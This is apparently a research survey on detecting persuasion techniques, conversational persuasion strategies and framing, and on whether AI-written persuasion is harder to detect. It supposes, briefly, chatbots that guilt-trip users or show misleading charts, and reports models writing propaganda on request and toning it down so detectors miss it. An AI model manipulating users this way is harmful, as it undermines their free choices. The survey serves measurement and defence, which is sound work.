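| Image only, including the text on it | 0.592 | 0.379 |
| Image and separate text | 0.613 | 0.384 |
| Random labels, for comparison | 0.376 | 0.256 |

Models scored higher on both collections when they could see the image, but this gain was much smaller than the gap in scores between the collections. Translation explains little of that gap, since GPT-4.1-mini did almost equally well on the English originals. Part of the gap comes from the mix of labels, because random guessing also scored 0.12 lower on the Ukrainian memes. Many of the Ukrainian memes contain no technique, but models often labelled them anyway. They also require more knowledge of local culture and the war. The English memes have been available to researchers since 2021, so the models may have seen some of them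 in training.

GPT-4.1-mini's macro F1 was only 0.36 on the translated memes and 0.20 on the Ukrainian ones. The other three models had at most eight billion parameters, and far more capable models were available by then, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The labels on the Ukrainian memes are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed only moderately.

Competitions on Arabic memes provide less evidence about naming techniques because their tasks are broader. According to the survey *Arabic Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025), the meme task at ArAIEval in 2024 was to separate propagandistic memes from others. The organisers of the 2021 competition deliberately avoided this judgement, since a meme can use a technique without being propaganda. *ArPoMeme* (2026) describes one system for the Arabic task that used late fusion and added training examples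 generated by ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. A newer competition, *ArGuard Shared Task* (2026), covers hateful memes instead of persuasion techniques.

### Assistants that speak or produce images

An assistant that speaks or draws can also influence people in ways that a transcript doesn't record. For example, when a user asks whether to cancel a subscription, a voice assistant might reply, "Of course, that's your decision", in a hurt tone that makes the user feel guilty. Another assistant might correctly write that a fund grew by 2%, but show a chart whose vertical axis starts at 99% of the fund's original value, which makes the growth look enormous. A detector that analyzes only the words would probably flag neither reply.

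A developer can estimate how much a text-only detector misses by copying the two-stage labelling used for the 2021 memes. Annotators first label the transcript, then hear the recording or see the picture and add any techniques they now notice. A second group should label the transcript twice without the recording or picture, to show how many of the added labels come just from looking again.

The developer could also have a model describe the voice or picture in words and give the description to a text detector. This works only if the description includes the relevant detail. "A line chart of the fund's value" would leave out the misleading axis, and "rows of empty chairs" would be useless without the caption about a huge crowd.

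Whether to give partial credit depends on how the developer will use the labels. If the developer wants to compare how often two versions of an assistant use emotional pressure, confusing guilt with fear matters little, and hierarchical F1 is a reasonable measure. But a warning that tells users which tactic the assistant is using must name the right one, so the developer should score the detector for that use by exact technique. If the detector can reliably identify only groups of techniques, the warning can name the group instead.

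## How are persuasion strategies labelled in conversation?

In a conversation, unlike in a news article or meme, a persuader can change approach when the other person objects, and so can a chatbot. Researchers who study persuasion in conversation usually label whole sentences or turns instead of spans. They call these labels persuasion strategies, and they include legitimate moves, such as giving reasons, as well as dubious ones. Some datasets also record what the other person did in the end, which lets researchers check whether particular strategies are associated with success. The associations found so far are weak.

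### Ten ways to ask for a donation

*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi et al., 2019) introduces PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 typed conversations. The team paired online workers and randomly made one the persuader and the other the target. The persuader had to get the target to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on strategies, with example sentences, while targets knew only that they would be discussing a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered the amount they wanted to give. The target donated in 545 conversations (54%).

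The team labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence, because half of the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings. The table shows the ten strategies and how many of the persuaders' sentences used each.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or an objective source to earn trust | 779 |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate | 362 |
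| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence that a donation will help | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to arouse empathy, anger or guilt, or tells a moving story | 237 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the target's opinion of the charity or interest in it | 180 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the target has heard of the charity | 167 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the target's own life, such as past donations or children | 151 |
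| Self-modelling | Offers to donate too, as an example to follow | 150 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Makes a small request to prepare for a larger one | 134 |
| Personal story | Tells how someone gave or benefited | 91 |

Another 1,737 sentences, such as greetings, contain no strategy. The list of strategies is much broader than the lists for news, since even explaining how to donate counts as a strategy.

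Wang and colleagues' first classifier labelled each sentence with one of the ten strategies or "no strategy", with an accuracy of 0.748 and a macro F1 of 0.596. Always choosing the most common label, "no strategy", would give an accuracy of 0.40. The paper lists this baseline as 0.181, which is the share of credibility appeals.

Many of the classifier's mistakes involved sentences that fit two labels. For example, "Even five cents can help save children's life" is foot-in-the-door because it makes a small request, but the classifier could label it a logical appeal because it also gives a reason to donate.

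### Why people agreed more than they did on news

Four research assistants labelled ten conversations and used their disagreements to revise the definitions. They then practised twice on five more, reaching a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 for every label, and labelled the rest separately. Agreement was lower among the annotators of the 2023 news corpus, with an alpha of 0.342.

One likely reason for the difference is that the units were fixed. In news, annotators often disagreed because one of them had missed a phrase, whereas here they had to decide about every sentence. There were also fewer labels, and all the conversations had the same topic and goal. Annotators are unlikely to disagree about a sentence such as "Have you heard of Save the Children?" Persuaders may also have copied the example sentences in their tips.

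The figure may also overstate the quality of the labels, because it comes from practice rounds on only five conversations. At the collection's average rates, five conversations would contain about 72 sentences by persuaders, of which only one or two would be personal stories.

In other collections, annotators disagree about some strategies even with fixed units and a single topic. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) contains negotiations between pairs of people who pretend to be neighbours at a campsite and divide up food, water and firewood. Three annotators labelled whole turns with nine strategies. Alpha was 0.89 for arguing from someone else's needs, as in "we got kids on this trip, they need food too", but only 0.42 for empathy and for encouraging cooperation. A mention of children is easier to recognise consistently than empathy is. The team left the two labels with 0.42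 agreement out of its analysis.

Using a short list of labels doesn't ensure that annotators agree either. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) reduced the strategies in PersuasionForGood to logical, emotional and credibility appeals, but GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of only 0.33. They therefore scored their own detector against GPT-4's labels, which measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than accuracy.

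### When the previous turn changes the label

The same words can serve different purposes depending on what was said before them. *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (Chen, Ghosal and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a conversation in which the target asks, "Do you donate to this charity?" and the persuader answers, "I do." The answer is self-modelling, because the persuader is setting an example. If the target had asked, "Do you live in Ohio?", the same answer would contain no strategy.

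Chatbot replies can be just as ambiguous. "Are you sure?" may be pressure if a user has asked to cancel a subscription, but it is a sensible precaution if the user has asked to delete every file on a computer.

Some strategies also extend over several turns. Foot-in-the-door is by definition a small request followed by a larger one, but Wang and colleagues' examples include single sentences that only praise small donations. A label on one sentence doesn't show whether a larger request followed.

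Studies have tested whether classifiers improve when they can use the rest of the conversation. Wang and colleagues added the target's previous reply. Chen and colleagues and *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (2020) used more of the conversation and a stronger language model, RoBERTa.

| Macro F1 on persuaders' strategies | Sentence alone | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.590 | 0.593 |
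| *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* | 0.604 | 0.620 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.633 | 0.641 |

Chen and colleagues' score rose further, to 0.655, when the software also processed each speaker's sentences as a separate sequence. But *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* found that context slightly lowered the score for labelling the targets' replies. Context helped the same kind of model far more in recognising what users want when they book trains or restaurants, raising F1 from 0.86 to 0.96. Previous turns are a strong clue in that task because someone booking a train usually keeps talking about the train, while persuaders switch strategies more freely.

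In *Do You Know My Emotion?*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022) had their software estimate the target's emotional reaction and use it as a further clue to the persuader's strategy. Macro F1 rose from 0.617 to 0.654, about the same as Chen and colleagues' best result two years earlier.

Overall scores can understate how much context matters, because most sentences can be labelled without it. If one sentence in ten depends on the previous turn, and a classifier without context labels half of these correctly, even perfect use of context would raise accuracy by only five percentage points. A developer testing a detector on chatbot replies should therefore collect replies that depend on the previous turn, such as "Are you sure?", and score them separately.

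### Three language models and 41 strategies

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) extended the labels to all 1,017 conversations in PersuasionForGood. They used a finer list of 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus nine labels for greetings and other routine talk. Three language models, Qwen3:30b, Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi-4, each labelled all 10,600 persuader turns. The prompt contained the definitions and up to five previous turns. The models chose a category first, then a strategy within it.

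The models agreed fairly well on whether a turn was persuasion or routine talk, with pairwise kappas of 0.66 to 0.75. Agreement was lower for categories (0.44 to 0.62) and for individual strategies (0.38 to 0.54). All three models chose the same strategy in only 34.1% of turns. Some of the disagreement may come from allowing only one label per turn. If a turn contains a statistic and a sad story, two models can give it different labels that both fit.

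An expert in persuasion checked 100 of the labels and accepted 84. The check was not blind, so the expert may have accepted labels they would not have chosen. Petrova and colleagues also compared Qwen's labels with the human ones from 2019, but the two lists differ so much that the researchers first had to reduce both to three groups: appeals, questions and everything else. Even on this easier task, macro F1 was 0.70 and kappa was 0.51.

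### Strategies and donations

Wang and colleagues looked for links between the ten strategies and donations in 252 of the labelled conversations. Only one strategy, donation information, was significantly linked to donations at the usual 5% level. If none of the strategies had an effect, ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one significant result 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that targets who had already decided to give may have asked how to donate.

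Petrova and colleagues used all the conversations and corrected for the number of tests. None of the 11 categories was significantly linked to donating. They also combined the nine most common categories in one statistical model to predict donations, and measured its fit with

pseudo R² = 1 − log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of the baseline.

The baseline gives every conversation the same chance of ending in a donation, equal to the average. A pseudo R² of 0 means the model fits no better than the baseline, and 1 means a perfect fit. The result was 0.015, so the categories explain, loosely speaking, about 1.5% of the variation in donating. Given one conversation that ended in a donation and one that didn't, the model would give the first a higher chance of a donation 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

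The strategies labelled in a conversation give little indication of whether the persuasion worked. This is partly because conversations share many of the same strategies. The average conversation contains between four and five, and 72% of conversations include appeals to norms, morality or values. The labels also leave out how well the persuader made the point, and labelling mistakes make any real link between strategies and outcomes look weaker.

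Labelling how prominent a strategy is would preserve more information than labelling only whether it is present. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 rated the prominence of ten strategies in each of 4,790 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

Adding the target's sentiment and interest in donating raised the pseudo R² to 0.082. But Qwen labelled both using everything the target wrote, including any agreement to donate, so they may partly reflect the outcome instead of predicting it.

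### The case of guilt

Petrova and colleagues tested individual strategies and found that only guilt induction was significantly linked to fewer donations. An example of guilt induction is "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?" They couldn't have found this link with the 2019 labels, which put guilt in the same category as empathy. The table uses Qwen's labels.

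| | Conversations | Ended in a donation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With guilt induction | 104 | 34 | 32.7% |
| Without | 913 | 511 | 56.0% |

The gap of 23 percentage points hardly helps to predict whether a given person will donate. Always predicting a donation would be right in 545 of the 1,017 conversations, while predicting a refusal whenever guilt appears, and a donation otherwise, would be right in 581.

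Guilt may put people off, but persuaders may also turn to it when the target is already refusing. The timing suggests that the second explanation plays a part. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of targets donated, compared with 34.3% when it appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it appeared late. Only the last figure differs significantly from the rate without guilt. Peng and colleagues found in the same collection that after a negative reaction, persuaders did not use the strategy again 75% of the time, which also suggests that they adapt to the target.

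Reverse causation could also explain why reciprocity, such as offering to match a donation, is associated with more donations (72.2% against 52.2%). Petrova and colleagues' example begins "That's great! Every bit helps", which sounds like a reply to someone who has already agreed to donate.

The three models' guilt labels seldom matched. Qwen flagged guilt in 104 conversations, Phi-4 in 36 and Mistral in 35, but all three flagged it in only 16. Yet for each model, the donation rate was 23 to 24 points lower in the conversations it flagged. Petrova and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the result is robust. However, all three models were given the target's earlier replies, so a reluctant target may have made them more likely to label the persuader's next turn as guilt induction. The labels would then partly reflect the target's resistance. Relabelling the persuader's turns with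 the target's replies hidden would show how much this matters, although some turns would be harder to interpret.

### Other conversations, and an experiment

The link between strategies and outcomes is also weak in other settings. In CaSiNo, Chawla and colleagues compared how often people used seven of the strategies with how many points they won, how satisfied they were and how much they liked their partner. Every correlation was below 0.2 in size. The strongest was between complaining about fairness and liking the partner less, and here too the dislike may have come before the complaints.

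*Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers group games in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, then vote. Annotators labelled 26,647 utterances with six strategies, such as accusation and defence. A model then used two players' strategies to predict whether one would vote for the other. It ranked pairs correctly 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

A randomised experiment can rule out reverse causation. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), a chatbot asked 790 people to donate to Save the Children. It was randomly assigned to begin with personal questions, questions about the charity and past donations, both, or neither. The opening made no significant difference to how many people donated, but with about 200 people per opening, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than ten percentage points. It also tested only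 the questions, since the chatbot used the same appeals in the same order with everyone.

In these collections, strategy labels don't predict outcomes well enough to serve as the early measure of risk Akbulut and colleagues had in mind. To find out whether a chatbot's guilt-tripping changes what people do, a developer would have to vary it at random, for example by having the chatbot give some users the same advice without it. The developer could still use the labels to check that the two versions differ as intended, and to find guilt-tripping they want to remove whether or not it works.

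## Can software detect how a text frames an issue?

A writer or chatbot can also influence people by choosing which true facts to mention, without using any recognisable technique. *A Survey of Computational Framing Analysis Approaches* (Ali and Hassan, 2022) describes a classic example in which one news story presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a test of free speech and another presented it as a threat to public safety. Both stories can be accurate, but people who read the free-speech story were more tolerant of the rally.

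In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines the term as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them stand out, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it. During the Cold War, for instance, American news often presented foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels and recommended US support for the other side.

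A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. According to Entman, US coverage before the 1991 Gulf War weighed an early attack on Iraq against giving sanctions more time, but left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A reporter can follow the rules of objective journalism and still give readers a one-sided picture. *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (2023) notes that journalists may frame a story inadvertently because they lack space.

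### Different uses of the word

Most frame detectors look for the aspect of an issue that a text emphasises, such as economics, morality or security. *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) gives the example of an article about a large protest, which might emphasise the cost to local businesses, the need for more police or the effect on the next election.

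In psychology, framing often means wording the same facts differently. Entman describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. Participants chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble that would save the same number on average. 72% chose the certain outcome when it was worded as "200 people will be saved", but only 22% did when it was worded as "400 people will die". A detector of news frames would probably label both versions "health and safety" and miss the difference.

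Research on dialogue sometimes also uses "framing" as a label for a single persuasion strategy, alongside logical or emotional appeals. Counting the turns with that label doesn't show which aspects of an issue a chatbot emphasises.

### The Media Frames Corpus

Social scientists traditionally drew up a separate list of frames for each issue, which made it hard to compare issues. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) instead used a general list meant to fit any policy issue. Its 14 frames, plus "other", are economic; capacity and resources; morality; fairness and equality; legality; policy prescription; crime and punishment; security and defence; health and safety; quality of life; cultural identity; public opinion; political; and external regulation and reputation.

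Nineteen undergraduates applied the list to US newspaper articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. They marked the passages that suggested each frame, then chose a primary frame for the whole article. Agreement on passages was very low. A version of Krippendorff's alpha for spans ranged from 0.08 on same-sex marriage to 0.23 on smoking. Card and colleagues consider this measure too harsh, because the score drops sharply when annotators start or end a passage in different places, and the guidelines said little about where passages should start or end. Agreement on the primary frame was much higher, though it never exceeded 0.70.

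Two annotators who labelled a 2006 *Denver Post* editorial marked exactly the same passages as economic, but disagreed about a paragraph on critics who want stricter immigration policies. One labelled it "policy prescription" and the other "public opinion". Both labels are defensible, and Card and colleagues treat such disagreements as useful information about how different readers understand a text.

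### Fourteen frames in nine languages

The 2023 SemEval competition used the same 14 frames in its second task, where teams had to list all the frames in each news article. For comparison, the table includes a program that lists every frame for every article, which is a baseline the organisers did not report. If articles contain *k* of the 14 frames on average, this program has a recall of 1 and a precision of *k*/14, so its micro F1 is 2*k*/(*k* + 14).

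| Language | Frames per test article | F1 from listing every frame | Best micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.711 |
| Polish | 5.9 | 0.59 | 0.673 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.654 |
| Italian | 3.8 | 0.43 | 0.617 |
| English | 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.579 |
| Spanish | 2.3 | 0.28 | 0.571 |
| French | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.553 |
| Greek | 2.9 | 0.34 | 0.546 |
| Russian | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.450 |

The best German system has the highest score and the best Russian system the lowest, but the Russian system beat the score for listing every frame by a much larger margin than the German one did. The best English system beat that baseline by only 0.08. Its score of 0.579 is well above the 0.376 that the best team reached on persuasion techniques in English, but this doesn't show that frames are easier to detect, because the frame task had fewer labels and asked about whole articles instead of paragraphs.

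Piskorski and colleagues report that MarsEclipse won in German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian. The team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa with contrastive training, which adjusts the model to give similar lists of numbers to articles with the same frames and dissimilar lists to articles with different frames. The method had to allow for articles that share only some frames. MarsEclipse's lead over the second-placed team ranged from 0.009 in Russian to 0.051 in German. The winner in Spanish also used contrastive training. SheffieldVeraAI won in English, Greek and Georgian by combining several models.

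*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* describes a tool with a later classifier built in, which averages a micro F1 of 0.62 and a macro F1 of 0.60 across nine languages. The classifier merges the frames into nine broader ones, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

### Language models as frame detectors

Large language models can look for frames without training examples. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two models fine-tuned on the Media Frames Corpus. Each model had to name the primary frame of articles from that corpus and of 300 Brazilian news articles.

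| Accuracy | US news | Brazilian news |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned on US news | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Multilingual-E5, fine-tuned on US news | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The fine-tuned models lost their large lead when the country, language and issues changed. GPT-4o's higher accuracy on Brazilian news is partly due to more lenient scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it matched either of two annotators. GPT-4o and Multilingual-E5 had the same F1 score, 0.50.

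Background knowledge affected the human labels too. A Portuguese annotator labelled an article about Brazilian scholarships "economic" because the word for them, *bolsas*, reminded her of the stock exchange. The Brazilian annotator knew that access to scholarships was a major political issue and chose "policy prescription". After discussion, their agreement over the whole collection reached an alpha of 0.78.

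*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses seven frames specific to one issue, the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States. Two human coders agreed with a kappa of 0.57 at first and 0.84 after discussing their differences. Claude Sonnet 4, working from instructions alone, agreed with one coder's final labels at 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Claude scored 0.95 on the frame about racial disparities and whether the name "monkeypox" was stigmatising, but 0.42 on the frame about preparing for epidemics. The scores for single frames are rough because the test set had only 100 articles, about nine of which contained the rarest frame.

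Fine-tuning can still have an advantage, even with newer models. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) tested models on frames related to time in English and German news. GPT-5.2 had a micro F1 of 0.31 without training examples, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.44 after fine-tuning.

The frames detected in a text also depend on which model is used. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025) used three Llama models to detect two opposing frames, based on strict and nurturing parenting. The two Llama 3 models' scores correlated at 0.72, but the larger one's scores correlated at only 0.19 with those of the older Llama 2 model. A developer who wants to track a chatbot's framing over time should therefore use the same detector throughout, or run any new detector on the old replies as well.

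Asking a model to explain its choice lets people check the label, but may also sway them. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues had Llama3-8B compare at least two frames before choosing one, which raised its macro F1 from 0.19 to 0.28 on a balanced set of 700 immigration articles. Ten people then labelled ten of the articles, together choosing three to six different frames for each, before they read the model's explanations. They rated the explanations about 3.9 out of 5 on average, even though the model's label differed from the corpus label on half the articles. Some said they would probably switch to the model's frame. Annotators who build a test set should therefore choose their labels before they see a model's reasoning, or the model may influence the reference labels.

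### Subject matter or slant?

Ali and Hassan argue that the 14 general frames are really topics. An article counts as economic if it focuses on costs or benefits, whatever it concludes about them. They suggest that both stories about the Klan rally could get the same label, "law and order, crime and justice", which would hide the difference between them.

An annotator could well separate the two stories in that example, because the list has one frame for rights and freedoms and another that includes public safety. The *Denver Post* editorial supports the criticism better. It reports that some economists believe immigrants produce a net gain and others a net loss, and both annotators labelled the passage "economic". Articles that mentioned only the gain or only the loss would get that label too. The browser tool even displays its frame labels under the heading "Topic".

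A frame therefore doesn't show which side a text takes. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of related concepts, distinguishes frames from stance, which is a position for or against something. One of its examples is the claim that banning firearms would cause innocent people to die. The frame is crime and security and the stance is against the ban, but a supporter could use the same frame to argue that the ban would save lives.

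Alonso del Barrio and colleagues reply that a general frame can also express a cause. A headline about migrant workers demanding equal pay has fairness as its subject, while one that blames unequal treatment for tensions at work uses fairness as an explanation. The frames can therefore be more than topics, but if a detector labels both headlines "fairness and equality", a reader still can't tell from the label whether fairness is the subject or the explanation.

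Frames designed for one issue can reveal a text's political slant better than general frames. Daffara and colleagues cite research on immigration in which the general frame "cultural identity" was only weakly associated with liberal texts. Splitting it into two frames clearly separated liberal texts from conservative ones, because liberals tended to present immigrants as a source of cultural diversity and conservatives as a threat to national cohesion. The drawback is that each issue needs its own set of frames, which somebody has to develop.

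Even a specific frame can include both sides of a dispute. The mpox frame on preparedness covers calls for aggressive action as well as resistance to them, and the frame on global relations covers international cooperation as well as putting national interests first. Whoever writes the list of frames has to separate these positions if the labels are meant to reveal slant.

Another solution is to compare texts about the same event. If ten newspapers cover one protest and only one leaves out the protesters' demands, the event can't explain the difference. The general frames become more informative in such a comparison because the texts share a subject and differ in emphasis.

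### Measuring slant in a chatbot's answers

It is hard to call a single chatbot reply slanted without something to compare it with. Suppose a user asks how immigration affects a town, and the chatbot writes about crowded schools and rising rents. These may be the most important effects in that town, and any short answer has to leave something out. As with card stacking, annotators can't tell from the text alone whether the selection is slanted.

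A developer can start by rewording the question, for example by asking the chatbot how immigration affects the town, what the town gains from it and what the town loses. If the chatbot mentions rents in all three answers but new businesses only when asked about gains, it probably favours one side. Replies also vary by chance, so the developer should ask each version many times and check that the answers differ more between versions than within them.

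*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study framing in the text models read, rather than the text they write. It tests whether reframing a headline about the same event leads a model to judge the headline more misleading or the event more severe. A developer could adapt this by giving a chatbot two accurate but differently framed accounts of one event and checking whether its advice changes.

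Software can also compare a model's answer with other models' answers to the same question, but the average answer isn't necessarily neutral. If every model learned from similar text and leaves out the same argument, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

For these comparisons, even an inaccurate detector can be useful. Suppose a frame appears in a share *r* of a model's replies, and the detector has a recall of *R* and wrongly flags a share *f* of the replies without the frame. The share of replies it flags is

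*rR* + (1 − *r*)*f*,

so the difference between two models is (*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*R* − *f*). With a recall of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, true shares of 60% and 40% appear as 50% and 40%. The detector halves the gap but gets its direction right. This works only if the error rates are the same for both models. If one model writes longer replies and the detector flags long replies more readily, it can report a gap where none exists. People should therefore label a sample of replies from each model to check.

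When a chatbot summarises a document, the developer can compare the summary with its source. Suppose an article about a planned reservoir has six paragraphs on the benefits and six on the harm to local farms, while the summary has one sentence on the benefits and three on the harm. The share of text about harm has risen from 50% to 75%, although every sentence may be accurate and free of persuasion techniques. A detector with only general frames might miss this change because "economic" could cover both the benefits and the harm. The developer would need a separate label for each.

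The comparison also has to allow for what readers need. A summary for farmers, for example, could reasonably spend more space on the harm to farms. A faithful summary of a one-sided article will also be one-sided, and that slant would show up in a comparison with other reports of the same plan but not in a comparison with the article itself.

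## Is persuasion written by AI harder to detect?

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on human writing, whereas a chatbot's replies come from a language model. Detectors are good at detecting persuasion that a model writes on request, and they detect a model's paraphrase of human persuasion nearly as well as the original. They do much worse when the model is told to make the persuasion less obvious.

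### Propaganda on request

Jose and colleagues trained two detectors on human-written news and applied them to articles by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3. The first labels whole articles as propaganda or not, and reached an F1 of 0.98 on human-written news. The second detects six common techniques at the sentence level. It reached an average F1 of 0.82, but this task is much easier than marking and naming the exact phrases for all 18 techniques.

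To get comparable topics, the researchers reduced 1,000 human-written articles to one-sentence theses, such as that disagreements over customs arrangements were making the Brexit talks uncertain. Each model then wrote both propaganda and neutral news articles from these theses. The first detector flagged 99% of the propaganda articles by GPT-4o and Mistral and 77% of those by Llama.

Llama's lower figure probably reflects milder writing more than missed propaganda. Annotators read 200 of Llama's articles without knowing the detector's labels. For each annotator, the detector missed at most one article they considered propaganda per batch of 100. It more often flagged articles that annotators didn't consider propaganda, and the annotator who read all 200 disagreed with 13 of its 85 flags.

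The instructions also made the propaganda easy to spot, because they asked for an extreme position, an urgent tone and no opposing views. They probably influenced which techniques the models used, too. The table compares the models' propaganda with propaganda written by people.

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
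| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as much | No clear difference | Twice as much |
| Name calling | About the same | A third as much | About half as much |

The team dropped doubt after comparing the classifier's counts with those of human annotators. The result for loaded language is the most reliable, with a kappa of 0.70 to 0.75 between classifier and annotators. For the other four techniques, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.60. The flag-waving result may be inflated, because the classifier reacts to phrases such as "our community" in any context. It also found more flag-waving in neutral articles by Llama and Mistral than in those by people. The comparison uses counts per article, so differences in article length could also affect the results.

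### Training a model not to write propaganda

Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt not to produce propaganda made no difference, and the detector still flagged 99% of its articles. Jose and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it on neutral articles only. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer the neutral article in each pair on the same thesis. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combined both methods in one step. The team then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new theses.

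| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

A drop in flags could mean that a model writes less propaganda or that it writes propaganda the detector misses. ORPO probably writes less propaganda, because two annotators read 50 of its articles, and one judged that 49 were not propaganda while the other judged that all 50 were not. The paper reports no such check for the other two methods. DPO's articles drew twice as many flags as SFT's despite containing slightly fewer techniques, so the number of techniques is only a rough guide to whether the first detector will flag an article.

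### The same message, rewritten four ways

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, compared AI-written persuasion with human originals. They took texts that people had labelled as persuasive from three sources: news in six languages from the 2023 SemEval competition, English posts by diplomats and government authorities, and comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models then produced four new versions of each text:

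- a paraphrase that was meant to be exactly as persuasive;
- a toned-down version, with subtler persuasion;
- an intensified version, with stronger persuasion;
- a new persuasive text based only on a neutral one-sentence summary.

The resulting collection, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts. Without any training examples, the same four models also classified each text by whether it contained persuasion.

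On the English texts, the average F1 was 0.7% lower for paraphrases than for the human originals and 20% lower for toned-down versions. It was 5% higher for intensified versions and 10% higher for the new texts. These are relative changes, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 counts as 20%. The table shows the detector whose F1 fell the most with toning down and the one whose F1 fell the least on news.

| English texts | Detector | Human | Paraphrase | Toned down | Intensified | New text |
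|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| News | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Diplomats' posts | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Diplomats' posts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ChangeMyView | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| ChangeMyView | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

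The pattern was the same in the other five languages. Toning down the text lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 by 38% to 43% and Gemini's by 9% to 15%. The team ran the detectors in July 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of these drops may be out of date.

### What the F1 scores leave out

Half the texts in each English test set are persuasive, so a program that labels every text persuasive gets an F1 of 0.667. On the human-written ChangeMyView comments, the four detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67, so by this measure they were little or no better than that program.

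A low F1 doesn't prove that a detector is guessing, however. To find out, one needs to know what share of persuasive texts it flags (its recall, *R*) and what share of non-persuasive texts it flags by mistake (*f*). The paper reports only F1, but for a balanced test set the three are related by

F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R* + *f*).

Modzelewski and colleagues used the same 500 non-persuasive human texts in every test on a given English collection. Each detector's *f* is therefore constant, so its F1 can change only if its recall changes.

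GPT-4.1 Mini's scores on the new texts give an estimate of *f*. On news, its F1 was 0.897 for texts by three of the models and 0.895 for texts by the fourth. Such similar scores suggest that it detected nearly all of these texts. If *R* is 1, an F1 of 0.897 means that *f* is 0.23, or 115 false alarms in 500 texts. The formula then gives the other recall figures.

| Share of texts GPT-4.1 Mini flagged (estimates) | News | Diplomats' posts | ChangeMyView |
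|---|---|---|---|
| Human, not persuasive | 23% | 31% | 80% |
| Human, persuasive | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Paraphrase | 66% | 78% | 84% |
| Toned down | 31% | 43% | 58% |
| Intensified | 85% | 89% | 91% |

On ChangeMyView, the detector flagged persuasive and non-persuasive comments at nearly the same rate, which makes sense if the forum's "non-persuasive" comments also try to change someone's mind. On news, the detector clearly distinguished persuasive from non-persuasive human text, but it flagged toned-down persuasion only slightly more often than text with no persuasion.

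F1 can also make a detector look worse than it is, as the German results show. The German set had 420 non-persuasive texts and 580 persuasive ones, so always answering "persuasive" would score 0.73. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.72 on the human texts. But by the same kind of estimate, it flagged 63% of the persuasive texts and only 17% of the others, which is far better than guessing.

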